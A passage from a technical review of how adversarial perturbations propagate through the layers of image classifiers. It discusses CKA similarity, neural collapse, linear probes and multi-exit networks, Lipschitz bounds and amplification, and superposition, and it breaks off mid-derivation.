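The two findings about early layers are compatible if attacks shift the activations in a similar way for many images. In the extreme case, an attack adds the same vector to the activations of every image. Subtracting each column's mean removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1. The clean and attacked activations could still form two separate clouds if the shift is large compared with the distances between neighbours.

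Another similarity measure would not necessarily reveal the shift. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) used CKA and three alternatives, and all four ignore differences that are only rotation, reflection, scaling or translation. One alternative, the Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Cianfarani and colleagues report that Procrustes gave them similar high-level insights to CKA. That agreement weakens some objections, but it can't rule out a uniform shift.

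Real shifts will differ somewhat between images, and CKA can miss much of that variation too. The reason is that it gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much. They split a set of activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. Then they replaced the $k$-th component with random noise of the same variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the score between the original activations and the altered ones is approximately

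$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The squares make small components almost irrelevant. Take a made-up layer with four components that account for 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the variance:

| Components replaced by noise | Share of variance destroyed | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 5% | 0.996 |
| Second | 10% | 0.985 |
| Second, third and fourth | 20% | 0.977 |
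| First | 80% | 0.023 |

If the first component reflected overall brightness and the other three contained all the information that distinguishes cats from dogs, an attack could scramble those three and the score would still be 0.98. Cloos and colleagues confirmed the formula on recordings from monkeys' brains, but the algebra also applies to a layer of a classifier.

Tests on trained networks show the same weakness. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest.

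That 2021 paper reports that, in the model's last layer, the change in CKA became detectable only after 97% of the components had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe on the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With Procrustes, the change became detectable at about 85%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes a similar test on the first and last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the average threshold for CKA was 99%. Both tests counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random starting weights. That criterion is strict for comparing two sets of activations from the same network, where a fall in CKA from 1 to 0.95 may already be meaningful.

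Cianfarani and colleagues knew of the deletion result but argue that it doesn't affect their analysis because they never compare activations with components removed. I don't think that reason is sufficient, since CKA would be insensitive to an attack that changes only low-variance directions, just as it is insensitive to deleting them.

Similarity between the images also inflates early-layer scores. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues compared the first layers of two ResNets whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. Although the two networks had nothing useful in common, their CKA on 20 CIFAR-10 images was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. Images with similar pixels produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network. Cui and colleagues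 corrected for this by estimating the part of each similarity table that pixel similarities could predict and subtracting it, which lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.72 respectively. They did not study attacks, but a clean image and its attacked version have nearly identical pixels, so we should expect an early-layer score close to 1 from any network, robust or not.

Two further criticisms matter less here. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate of CKA drifts towards 1, even for unrelated random data, when a layer has far more activations than there are images. Early convolutional layers have very many activations, but Cianfarani and colleagues used a batched estimate designed to avoid this bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no estimate of CKA can be strictly unbiased, but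 a small remaining bias would hardly turn a low score into a high one.

The other criticism is that low scores can be misleading. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the images' activations far enough in one direction can sharply lower CKA, even if a linear classifier could still separate the classes exactly as before. Moving a single image's activations can be enough. Late-layer activations certainly change under attack, because the predicted labels change, but the depth at which the score drops could depend partly on a few extreme images.

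Klabunde and colleagues (2025) tested whether an earlier finding, that adversarially trained networks resemble one another more than ordinary ones do, was an artefact of CKA. On ImageNet, all four similarity measures showed that the resemblance grows with robustness, so the finding was not specific to CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, the trend mostly disappeared. The study compared different networks in their second-to-last layers, not clean and attacked images in one network, but the result is a reason to be careful about generalising from CIFAR-10 and two ten-class datasets. Klabunde and colleagues also found that similar activations do not guarantee similar answers. On ImageNet, the three measures that use the whole set of activations gave higher similarity for images on which two networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

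### Class structure under attack

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, asked whether attacked images stay grouped by their true class. They started from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the second-to-last layer, the activations for each class converge towards their mean, and the class means spread out until the angle between any two, measured from their common centre, is the same. With ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees. The network then in effect assigns each image to the nearest class mean.

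Su and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. When grouped by true class, the attacked images no longer collapsed at all. They had moved close to the direction of another class's mean, which the researchers call cluster leaping. Random noise of comparable size had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the perturbation's direction, not its size.

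Cluster leaping can be consistent with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that attacked features do not imitate clean ones. Su and colleagues mainly measured the direction of a single vector for the whole image, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel mapped vectors from single positions. Collapse also packs the clean images of a class so tightly that an attacked image can be close to the wrong class's mean, relative to the distance between classes, and still lie outside that class's clean images.

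Cluster leaping also shows that a high CKA score does not rule out a successful attack. Su and colleagues attacked every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on in a circle, and every attack succeeded. If the leaps were perfect, images of the same class would still sit together and all classes would still be equally far apart. The table of similarities would then be unchanged, so CKA would be exactly 1 even though every image was misclassified. The real leaps were imperfect, so the actual score would be lower. Still, the near-zero scores that Cianfarani and colleagues found in final layers probably arose because their attacks had no fixed target, so images of one class could scatter to several wrong classes.

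Su and colleagues then measured collapse at every depth. In the early layers of the ordinary networks, attacked images clustered by true class as much as clean ones did. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class mean in an early layer got about 40% of attacked images right in both the training and test sets, compared with 10% for guessing and none for the full network. This advantage disappeared in later layers.

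This is better evidence than a high CKA, because it concerns the true class and not just the arrangement of the images. But it doesn't quite support their remark that clean and attacked data are "indistinguishable" to the early layers. Images of one class differ so much in an early layer that a small shift would barely affect the grouping, and Siddiqui and Breuel could tell clean from attacked data after the first block. Also, the 40% comes from attacks on the full network's output, not from an adaptive attack on the simple classifier.

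Robustness does not require neural collapse. Adversarial training produced collapse on both clean and attacked training images, with the same class means for each. TRADES, a robust training method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, also produced robust networks, but with far less collapse.

### From a difference to a cause

Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that their study can only find correlations, and that establishing causes would take further work. Ghofrani and colleagues, however, write that increasing the similarity between clean and attacked activations improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. They increased the perturbation budget during training, and the similarity rose. But a larger training budget changes every layer's weights, so the greater similarity may be a result of robustness. To show that it is a cause,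 they would have to raise the similarity directly, without changing the rest of the training.

Siddiqui and Breuel reach the opposite conclusion about where the vulnerability arises, attributing it to the early differences. Their plots can't establish that either, because any successful attack causes some early difference. Later layers might ignore the part of that difference that makes clean and attacked vectors easy to tell apart, while a much less visible part changes the label. Siddiqui and Breuel's stronger evidence, like that of Bakiskan and colleagues, comes from retraining parts of the network.

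Ordinary and robust networks are also hard to compare because researchers normally attack each network with perturbations computed for that network, so the two curves reflect different perturbations as well as different weights. A lower ratio in the robust network's first layers could mean that those layers suppress perturbations in general, or that the attack on that network uses a different kind of perturbation. Feeding the same attacked images to both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

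An experimenter could also test whether the early shift matters by averaging the change from clean to attacked activations after the first block, adding that average to the activations of clean images, and running the remaining layers. If the predicted labels stay correct, the shared shift is not enough to cause the errors. Subtracting the average from the activations of attacked images would show whether the attack depends on it. If the labels stay wrong after the subtraction, the harmful part of the early change is specific to each image, and a defence that only corrects the average shift would not remove it.

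## What inner layers still recognise, and attacks aimed at them

Su and colleagues correctly classified about 40% of attacked images from an early layer, although the full network misclassified all of them. Linear probes can test this more thoroughly, because training a probe finds the activations that best separate the classes. Researchers can use probes to check which class an attacked image still resembles at each depth. They can also attack the probes, and those attacks work at every depth tried, including the first layer.

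### Reading the class at every depth

Let $h_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, written as one long vector. A linear probe turns them into one logit per class:

$$z_l = W_l\,h_l(x) + b_l$$

The experimenter freezes the network and trains only the probe's weights $W_l$ and constants $b_l$ on labelled images. The probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so if it classifies new images well, the class must be fairly easy to read from that layer.

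In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, then trained probes on its layers, using one pass through the training images for each probe. They then attacked 128 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, pushing the network's final output towards a wrong class.

On clean images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On attacked images, their accuracy was only slightly lower through most of the network, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The probability of the attack's target class rose only in those last layers. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, probes in the middle of the network still mostly classified the image as a dog.

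The early part of the curve is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because probes on early layers classify poorly even on clean images and so have less accuracy to lose.

It is also unclear from the result whether the early and middle layers resist small perturbations or the attack simply didn't target them. PGD follows the gradient of the final loss, and changing the output of a probe at layer 10 does not raise that loss.

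### Attacking one layer and reading the others

To tell these explanations apart, Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed the attack at an inner layer. For a chosen layer $\alpha$, they looked for the perturbation that raises the loss of that layer's probe:

$$\delta_\alpha = \arg\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L\big(W_\alpha h_\alpha(x+\delta) + b_\alpha,\; y\big)$$

The budget $\epsilon$ was again 8/255. They ran the attacked images through the network and recorded the accuracy of every probe. They show the results for attacks on layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, using 512 images. (ResNet152 arranges most of its convolutions in 50 blocks, so these numbers probably count blocks and a few other steps.)

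In all five cases, accuracy at the attacked layer dropped to zero. Probes at nearby depths also lost accuracy, while distant ones mostly kept theirs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe roughly a three-way split between early, middle and late layers, because attacks on one group did little to probes in the other two.

So the second explanation is right, at least for this network. Early probes look safe under a standard attack because that attack isn't aimed at them, but an attacker who targets them can make them fail completely with the same budget. The same caution applies to any study that measures early layers only under attacks on the final output, including most of the similarity studies.

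An early probe is easy to attack, as its large number of inputs would suggest. The network takes pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, and its first pooling step produces 64 maps of 56 × 56, or 200,704 activations. A ten-class probe on these activations has about two million weights. Many tiny shifts in the activations can add up to a large change in the probe's sum, as in the toy network with a hundred early units.

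With that many dimensions and only 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, very different sets of weights could fit the data equally well, and an attack on one probe might not fool a second probe trained on the *same* layer. Weak transfer between layers would then be poor evidence about the effect of depth. The damage at neighbouring layers counts against this, since their probes were trained separately. Training several probes per layer and measuring the transfer between them would settle the question.

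### Fooling a probe without fooling the layer

An attack that fools the probe at layer 10 doesn't necessarily remove the information about the true class from that layer. Layer 27 receives the image only through the layers before it, so if its probe still gives the right answer, the activations at layer 10 must contain enough information to work out that answer. In that case, the attack has changed the part of the activations that the layer-10 probe relies on but left enough of the rest intact for later layers to recover the class.

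Suppose a layer has two activations, $u$ and $v$, both positive for dogs and negative for cats. The probe uses only $u$, and the later layers use only $v$. An attack on the probe makes $u$ negative for a dog image but leaves $v$ positive, so the network still outputs "dog". An attack on the final output changes the sign of $v$ instead, which doesn't affect the probe. Neither attack transfers to the other's target, even though both change activations in the same layer.

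Older attacks on inner layers were more ambitious. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a method that changes an image until its activations at a chosen layer come close to those of a different image $x_t$, by reducing the distance

$$\|h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x_t)\|$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a similar attack by Sabour and colleagues. The pictures they reconstructed from the attacked activations resembled the target image. If such an attack matched the target's activations exactly, every later layer would compute what it computes for the target, so the final answer would change too. The finding of weak transfer therefore applies to attacks that fool a probe and need not hold for attacks that imitate a whole layer.

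Under the standard attack, too, when a middle probe still recognises the dog, the later layers have received enough information to give the right answer but have failed to use it. This resembles the second toy network, in which an ear-shape unit had zero weight and retraining the late unit was enough. But the ear-shape unit was useful because the attacker couldn't shift it far. An attack within the same budget can reduce the accuracy of ordinary probes to zero, so retraining the late layers to rely on the information those probes read would give the attacker a new target.

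A probe also can't show that the network used the information, as Huang and Chang's counting experiment demonstrated. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens, which applies a language model's final read-out step to its inner layers. It notes that a prediction visible at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information that matters may not show up at all.

### How far attacks spread between exits

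Multi-exit networks give more precise numbers. They have several classifiers, called exits, at different depths, so that a device can stop early and save computation. Unlike probes, the exits are trained together with the network, so the early layers learn to support an early answer.

*NEO-KD* (2023) measured how far attacks spread between the seven exits of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100. It selected test images that all seven exits classified correctly, attacked one exit at a time with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, and counted how often each exit then misclassified the images.

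| Attacked exit | Errors at exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 27% | 28% | 32% | 73% | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 16% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 21% | 36% | 80% |

Attacks succeeded on 73–82% of images at the exit they targeted and on an average of 23.68% at other exits. Transfer weakened with distance, as in the ResNet152, but it didn't vanish. The decline was gradual, with no sign of three separate groups.

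Depth alone doesn't determine how well attacks transfer between exits, because training can change it. When the experimenters trained the earlier exits to copy the last one's predictions, average transfer rose to 33.36%. A method that taught the exits to differ in their wrong guesses lowered it to 20.12%. A network whose layers agree more closely may therefore also share more weaknesses.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Triple Wins* that a network trained only against attacks on its final output can remain vulnerable to attacks on earlier outputs. They added six early exits to a ResNet-38 and let each image leave at the first exit whose prediction was confident enough. They trained one version, including all its exits, on images attacked through the final output. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 42.74% against new attacks on the final output, 12.02% against attacks on the first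 exit and 5.58% against attacks on the second. In MobileNetV2, the drop was smaller, from 46.69% to 37.40% for attacks on the first exit.

Their undefended ResNet-38 had an accuracy of at most 0.13% whichever exit they attacked. This does not necessarily contradict weak transfer, because the figure is for the whole system, not for each exit. An attack on the final output can succeed by fooling the earlier exits, or by leaving them too uncertain to answer, so that the image reaches the last one. The result shows how fragile the system was, but not how often one attack fooled several exits.

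### One perturbation for many layers

Weak transfer means that fooling one layer doesn't automatically fool the others, but an attacker can target them all at once by including them in the loss.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose there are $k$ read-outs, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights drawn independently from the same bell curve. An attack on one read-out moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of that read-out's weight for the pixel. On average, the attack does not change the other read-outs, so transfer is zero.

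A joint attack adds up the $k$ weights at each pixel and follows the sign of the total. The total is typically $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as a single weight, and each read-out receives $1/k$ of the combined effect. Compared with an attack on that read-out alone, the shift is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With three unrelated groups of layers, a joint attack keeps about 58% of its strength against each. With a budget of 8/255, it affects each group as much as a 4.6/255 attack on that group alone. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests of an ordinary ResNet152, the final output lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255, so 4.6/255 would be more than enough there. This estimate is rough because real networks aren't linear and their layers aren't independent, but it shows that a joint attack could still work even if attacks on one group didn't transfer to the others at all.

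Experiments support this. *NEO-KD* also attacked the average loss of all seven exits at once. With 100 steps of PGD, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 16.8% and 19.4% at every exit, so the average test image was misclassified at 5.7 of the seven, though some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. On ImageNet, the same kind of attack with a budget of 2/255 reduced accuracy to between 18% and 29% at the five exits of another adversarially trained network.

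Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers' predictions using a method they call CrossMax, which keeps one overconfident layer from dominating. They hoped this would force an attacker to fool many layers at once. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut the robust accuracy of a network built this way from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

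### Probing for shapes and colours

A probe for the class can't show which features an attack changes. One small exploratory project therefore trained probes for simple concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid", with a separate probe for each concept at each layer of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. The dataset covered 36 classes of fruit and vegetables, with about 2,600 training images and 336 test images, and two annotators labelled the concepts by hand. The researchers then tracked the probes' outputs while an iterative gradient attack changed the picture.

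When the attack turned a lemon into a tomato, the "ovaloid" probability at layer 11, the last layer, gradually fell and the "sphere" probability rose. At layers 0 and 6, the "sphere" probability stayed the same. When the attack turned a tomato into a lemon, "sphere" disappeared at layer 11. When it turned a lemon into a banana, which is also yellow, the "yellow" probability didn't change at layers 0, 6 or 11.

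This looks like the ResNet152 result described in terms of features. The attack seems to change only the features that distinguish the two fruits, and only near the end of the network. But the researchers weren't confident that their probes measured the intended concepts, and they suspected that "sphere" might appear in later layers because of how they had labelled the images. The "sphere" probes were also less accurate in early layers on clean images, so an unchanged output at layer 0 could mean that the probe was insensitive there.

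Another problem is that shape and colour mostly follow from the type of fruit. Nearly every lemon in such a dataset is ovaloid and yellow, so a late probe for "ovaloid" may really respond to "lemon". Attacking the class would then change the probe's output even if the network had no separate representation of shape. The yellow result doesn't rule this out, since the output of a probe that detected lemons and bananas would also be unchanged. Sliced lemons or green bananas would make a better test, because their shape or colour doesn't follow from the class.

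### Vision transformers and larger datasets

Work on vision transformers broadly supports the late collapse under standard attacks. Islam and colleagues altered images from a hundred ImageNet classes so that each one's final representation matched that of a picture from another class. Across 500 pairs of clean and attacked images, similarity to the target picture rose in the last three layers, 9 to 11. Similarly, the target class became likely only in the last layers of the ResNet152. However, Islam and colleagues compared activations directly and didn't train probes.

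Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, trained a small classifier after each of a transformer's twelve blocks. Each classifier had four layers, so it could extract more information than a linear probe can. On photographs of the retina, which the network classified as healthy or diseased, PGD with a budget of about 8/255 reduced the final output's accuracy to 0%. A majority vote between the final output and the first five classifiers was still right 77.64% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on this task, and the attacker didn't know that the inner classifiers existed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's layer-targeted attacks suggest that an attacker who did know could reduce the vote's accuracy much further.

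In transformers, how much an early layer seems to recognise depends on the classifier used to read it. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) applied the network's own final classifier to each block's class token, the vector that a transformer uses to collect information for its answer. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was almost zero for the first six blocks, but it improved when they trained an extra module to adapt each block's output to the final classifier. Almalik and colleagues also found the early class tokens uninformative and used the vectors for the individual image patches instead. Low accuracy in an early block may therefore reflect a poorly suited classifier, and tests that use only the final classifier can't show whether an attack removed any information from that block.

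Naseer and colleagues then used the class information in the inner layers to strengthen the attack. They attacked all the blocks at once, and the resulting images fooled other networks much more often than images from a standard attack did.

Two studies examined how transformers recognise classes at different layers without an adversary. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, applied the final classifier at each layer to blurred and noisy ImageNet pictures. Fine-tuning on such pictures made the correct class emerge at an earlier layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compared linear probes across depths and found that middle layers perform better than final ones when the new pictures differ from the pretraining data. Final layers may thus be more fragile under several kinds of change, which would make their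 collapse under attack less distinctive. But blur, noise and new datasets aren't designed to exploit a layer's weak points, so these results can't show how the layers would respond to an attack aimed at them.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PGD to attack Qwen2.5-VL, a model that describes pictures in words. They altered 200 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make the model write "A coconut." They then compared where "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 possible tokens for attacked and clean images. Just after the image encoder, the word ranked 5,724 places higher than for clean images where the attack succeeded, and 3,619 places higher in a sample of images where it failed. By the last layer of the language part, it was still 3,754 places higher in the first group but 1,580 places lower in the second. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the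 language part largely determines whether an attack succeeds.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A linear probe just after the encoder could already separate the two groups fairly well, scoring 0.858 where guessing gives 0.5, so the encoder's output may have differed in ways that the rank of one word didn't capture. However, the labels partly depended on the same activations, which may have inflated that score. Another of their measurements, the rank of "coconut" after the word "A", was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, clean and attacked. They take this as a fixed property of the model, but the rank could also be constant because the picture didn't enter the calculation.

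## Why a small change at the input becomes a large one at the output

The oldest explanation for adversarial examples is that each layer amplifies a small change to the image. Measurements support this, although only carefully chosen perturbations grow. But amplification doesn't show which layer causes the error. Late divergence between the activations for the original and altered images doesn't show this either, because an attack on the output would produce it whichever layer was responsible. Newer work attributes the amplification to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions.

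### Gains that multiply

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put an upper limit on the growth. For each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network, they calculated a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying the constants $K_1, K_2, \dots$ gives a bound on the change at layer $l$:

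$$\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\| \le K_1K_2\cdots K_l\,\|\delta\|$$

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. The bound is the product of a constant for each layer, which limits how much that layer can amplify a change. AlexNet's constants ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that instability could begin in the first layer, since its constant is already above 1. They also warned that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough one would rule them out.

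Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, derive a version for a single image. For a small perturbation, the change at layer $l$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_l \approx D_lW_l\cdots D_2W_2\,D_1W_1\,\delta$$

Here $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, and $D_k$ contains the slopes of its activation function at that image. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for units with a positive value and 0 for those that ReLU has set to zero. The product of all these matrices is the network's Jacobian, which lists how strongly each pixel value affects each activation. The change at layer $l$ is at most the size of $\delta$ times the product of the layers' gains.

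Modest gains are enough to produce a large change. Suppose a perturbation starts at 2% of the signal, and every layer multiplies this relative change by the same factor:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, gain 1.3 per layer | 2% | 7% | 28% | 102% |
| Attack, gain 1.2 per layer | 2% | 5% | 12% | 31% |
| Random noise, gain 1 per layer | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With a gain of 1.3 per layer, the change grows to 102% of the signal after 15 layers, although no single layer amplifies it much. Lowering the gain of any one layer to 1 reduces the final change to 79%, whichever layer it is. Fourteen layers with a gain of 1 and one with a gain of 51 would also produce a final change of 102%. *A Few Large Shifts* found that real growth is uneven, but the final change alone isn't enough to determine how it built up.

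Reducing the change early does have the advantage that every later layer receives a smaller change. According to *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026), a disturbance of a given size added inside a network usually has a higher bound on its final effect if it enters at a shallow layer, because it passes through more layers. When an attacker alters the image, the change passes through every layer.

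Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how the perturbation grows through Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and called this the "error amplification effect". They noticed it after training a denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before classification, to restore attacked pixels to their original values. At a budget of 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy on white-box attacks fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left an error of 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

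To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the relative change at each layer for 30 attacked images. The perturbation left after denoising grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network it was almost as large as the change from the original attack, and much larger than the change from random noise. Removing most of the perturbation therefore didn't help, because the network still amplified the part that the denoiser missed.

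### Why the bound is so loose

The product of the constants is much larger than the real growth. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) calculated this product for the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, then ran a million random pairs of ImageNet pictures through each network. For each pair, they compared the distance between the outputs with the distance between the pictures.

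| Network | Product of the layers' constants | Largest ratio among real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.0073 |
| GoogLeNet | 9,670,000,000,000 | 0.048 |

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with the largest gain they found at individual training images. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true maximum gain is probably much closer to the lower figure. In a two-dimensional problem small enough to search thoroughly, the largest gain at the training points was 136, a dense search found 144, and the product bound was 389.

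One reason for the gap is that the bound assumes each layer receives the change it amplifies most, but different layers can amplify different directions. Suppose one layer doubles changes in direction A and halves those in direction B, while the next halves A and doubles B. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave every change at its original size.

Nonlinear steps also shrink differences. ReLU erases any difference between negative values, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. When Zou and colleagues removed the ReLU steps from GoogLeNet, the largest ratio among real pairs rose from 0.048 to 1,100.

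Zou and colleagues also calculated the Jacobian of AlexNet at 500 images. The largest gain for any small perturbation was 1.44, so even the worst perturbation hardly grew in absolute terms. But the distance between two different photographs shrank to less than 1% of its original size. Relative to those distances, the worst perturbation grew by a factor of about 200. "Amplification" can therefore mean that the network preserves a perturbation while compressing almost everything else. The factor of 200 applies only to extremely small perturbations, since the gain fell as they took larger steps. Still, a perturbation along the worst direction changed AlexNet's label at around 1% of the length of the image vector.

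A single layer's Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to where the problem lies. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing the network's output. This makes the first layer's constant ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller. AlexNet's first layer had a constant of 2.75 in the version Szegedy and colleagues studied and 0.26 in Zou and colleagues' version.

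Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found that three kinds of adversarial training produced robust networks whose layer norms were similar to or larger than those of non-robust networks. If large layer gains caused the vulnerability, the robust networks should have had smaller norms. Penalising large norms during training slightly reduced robustness. They also proved that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still give a constant output. For example, if a layer multiplies non-negative inputs by −1,000, the ReLU that follows sets every result to zero.

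Low amplification doesn't guarantee safety either. Liang and Huang tested an existing CIFAR-10 network whose design keeps the norm of every convolutional layer at 1 or below. Its accuracy was 72.2% on clean images but 8.4% under attack at 8/255. One reason may be that shifting each of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which may exceed the gap between two classes even if the network doesn't amplify it.

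The gain of the whole network is more informative than the gains of its individual layers. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports that adversarial training reduced the average size of the network's Jacobian on perturbed images, even though it didn't target this directly. Together with Liang and Huang's result, this suggests that adversarial training changes how the layers combine more than it shrinks each layer's gain. The two studies used different networks, so measuring both gains in the same network would be a better test.

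Adversarial examples can arise even without a long chain of layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, convolutional networks of fixed depth with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. Ignoring constant factors, this distance is 1.8% of $\|x\|$ for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for a typical ImageNet input. A single gradient step finds these examples. The distance is about the same for a single weighted sum with random weights. Even an untrained network is fragile because an attacker can change many pixel values slightly at once.

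### What the attack selects for

An attack searches the possible small perturbations of an input for one with an unusually large effect on the output, whereas random noise is not selected for its effect. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. PGD instead limits the size of the perturbation and searches for the one that gives the highest loss.

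A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a layer multiplies changes by 10 along one direction and by 0.9 along 999 others. Random noise is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, so its length changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2+999\times0.9^2}{1000}}\approx0.95$$

The noise shrinks slightly, while a perturbation along the one sensitive direction grows tenfold.

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) found this pattern in a real network. In the network's third stage, random perturbations shrank, but adversarial perturbations of the same initial size grew sharply towards the end. The adversarial perturbations grew because they lined up closely with the most sensitive direction of the stage's final unit, even though fewer directions had a gain above 1 in this stage than elsewhere in the network.

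This selection would make the divergence appear late even if the fault lay in the first layer, as it does in the toy cat-and-dog network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on early probes also fit this explanation, since the damage appeared at whatever depth the attacker targeted.

Liao and colleagues trained a second denoiser to bring the network's logits back to their clean values, whatever happened to the pixels. The resulting images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones, but the change at the final layer was close to that from random noise. This is the opposite of an attack, which turns a small change in the pixels into a large one at the final layer. Accuracy on the white-box attacks at 16/255 rose from 14.4% to 69.2%, but the attacks weren't designed to counter the denoiser, so this doesn't show that the defence is secure.

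How the growth is distributed over the layers depends on the network as well as on the attack's objective. The budget limits the change in the pixels but not in the first layer's activations. If the first layer greatly amplified changes in some direction that also affected the output, the attack could exploit this, and the activations would differ widely from the start.

The amplification also depends on the size of the perturbation, because the Jacobian describes only very small changes. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that larger adversarial perturbations were less aligned with the Jacobian's most sensitive direction. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) tested the approximation with random perturbations in five image encoders. In the four without adversarial training, the direction of the change began to depart from the linear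 prediction at similar perturbation sizes in all layers after the first blocks. One example in the paper is 0.15 grey levels, at which the most-changed pixel moves by about 0.7 levels out of 255. Gains measured at the clean image are therefore only a rough guide for a budget of 4 or 8 levels. PGD avoids this problem by recalculating the gradient after every step.

### Many small interferences

Superposition might explain where some of the gain comes from. A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. Feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activity $a_i$, and the layer's activations are the sum $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction:

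$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

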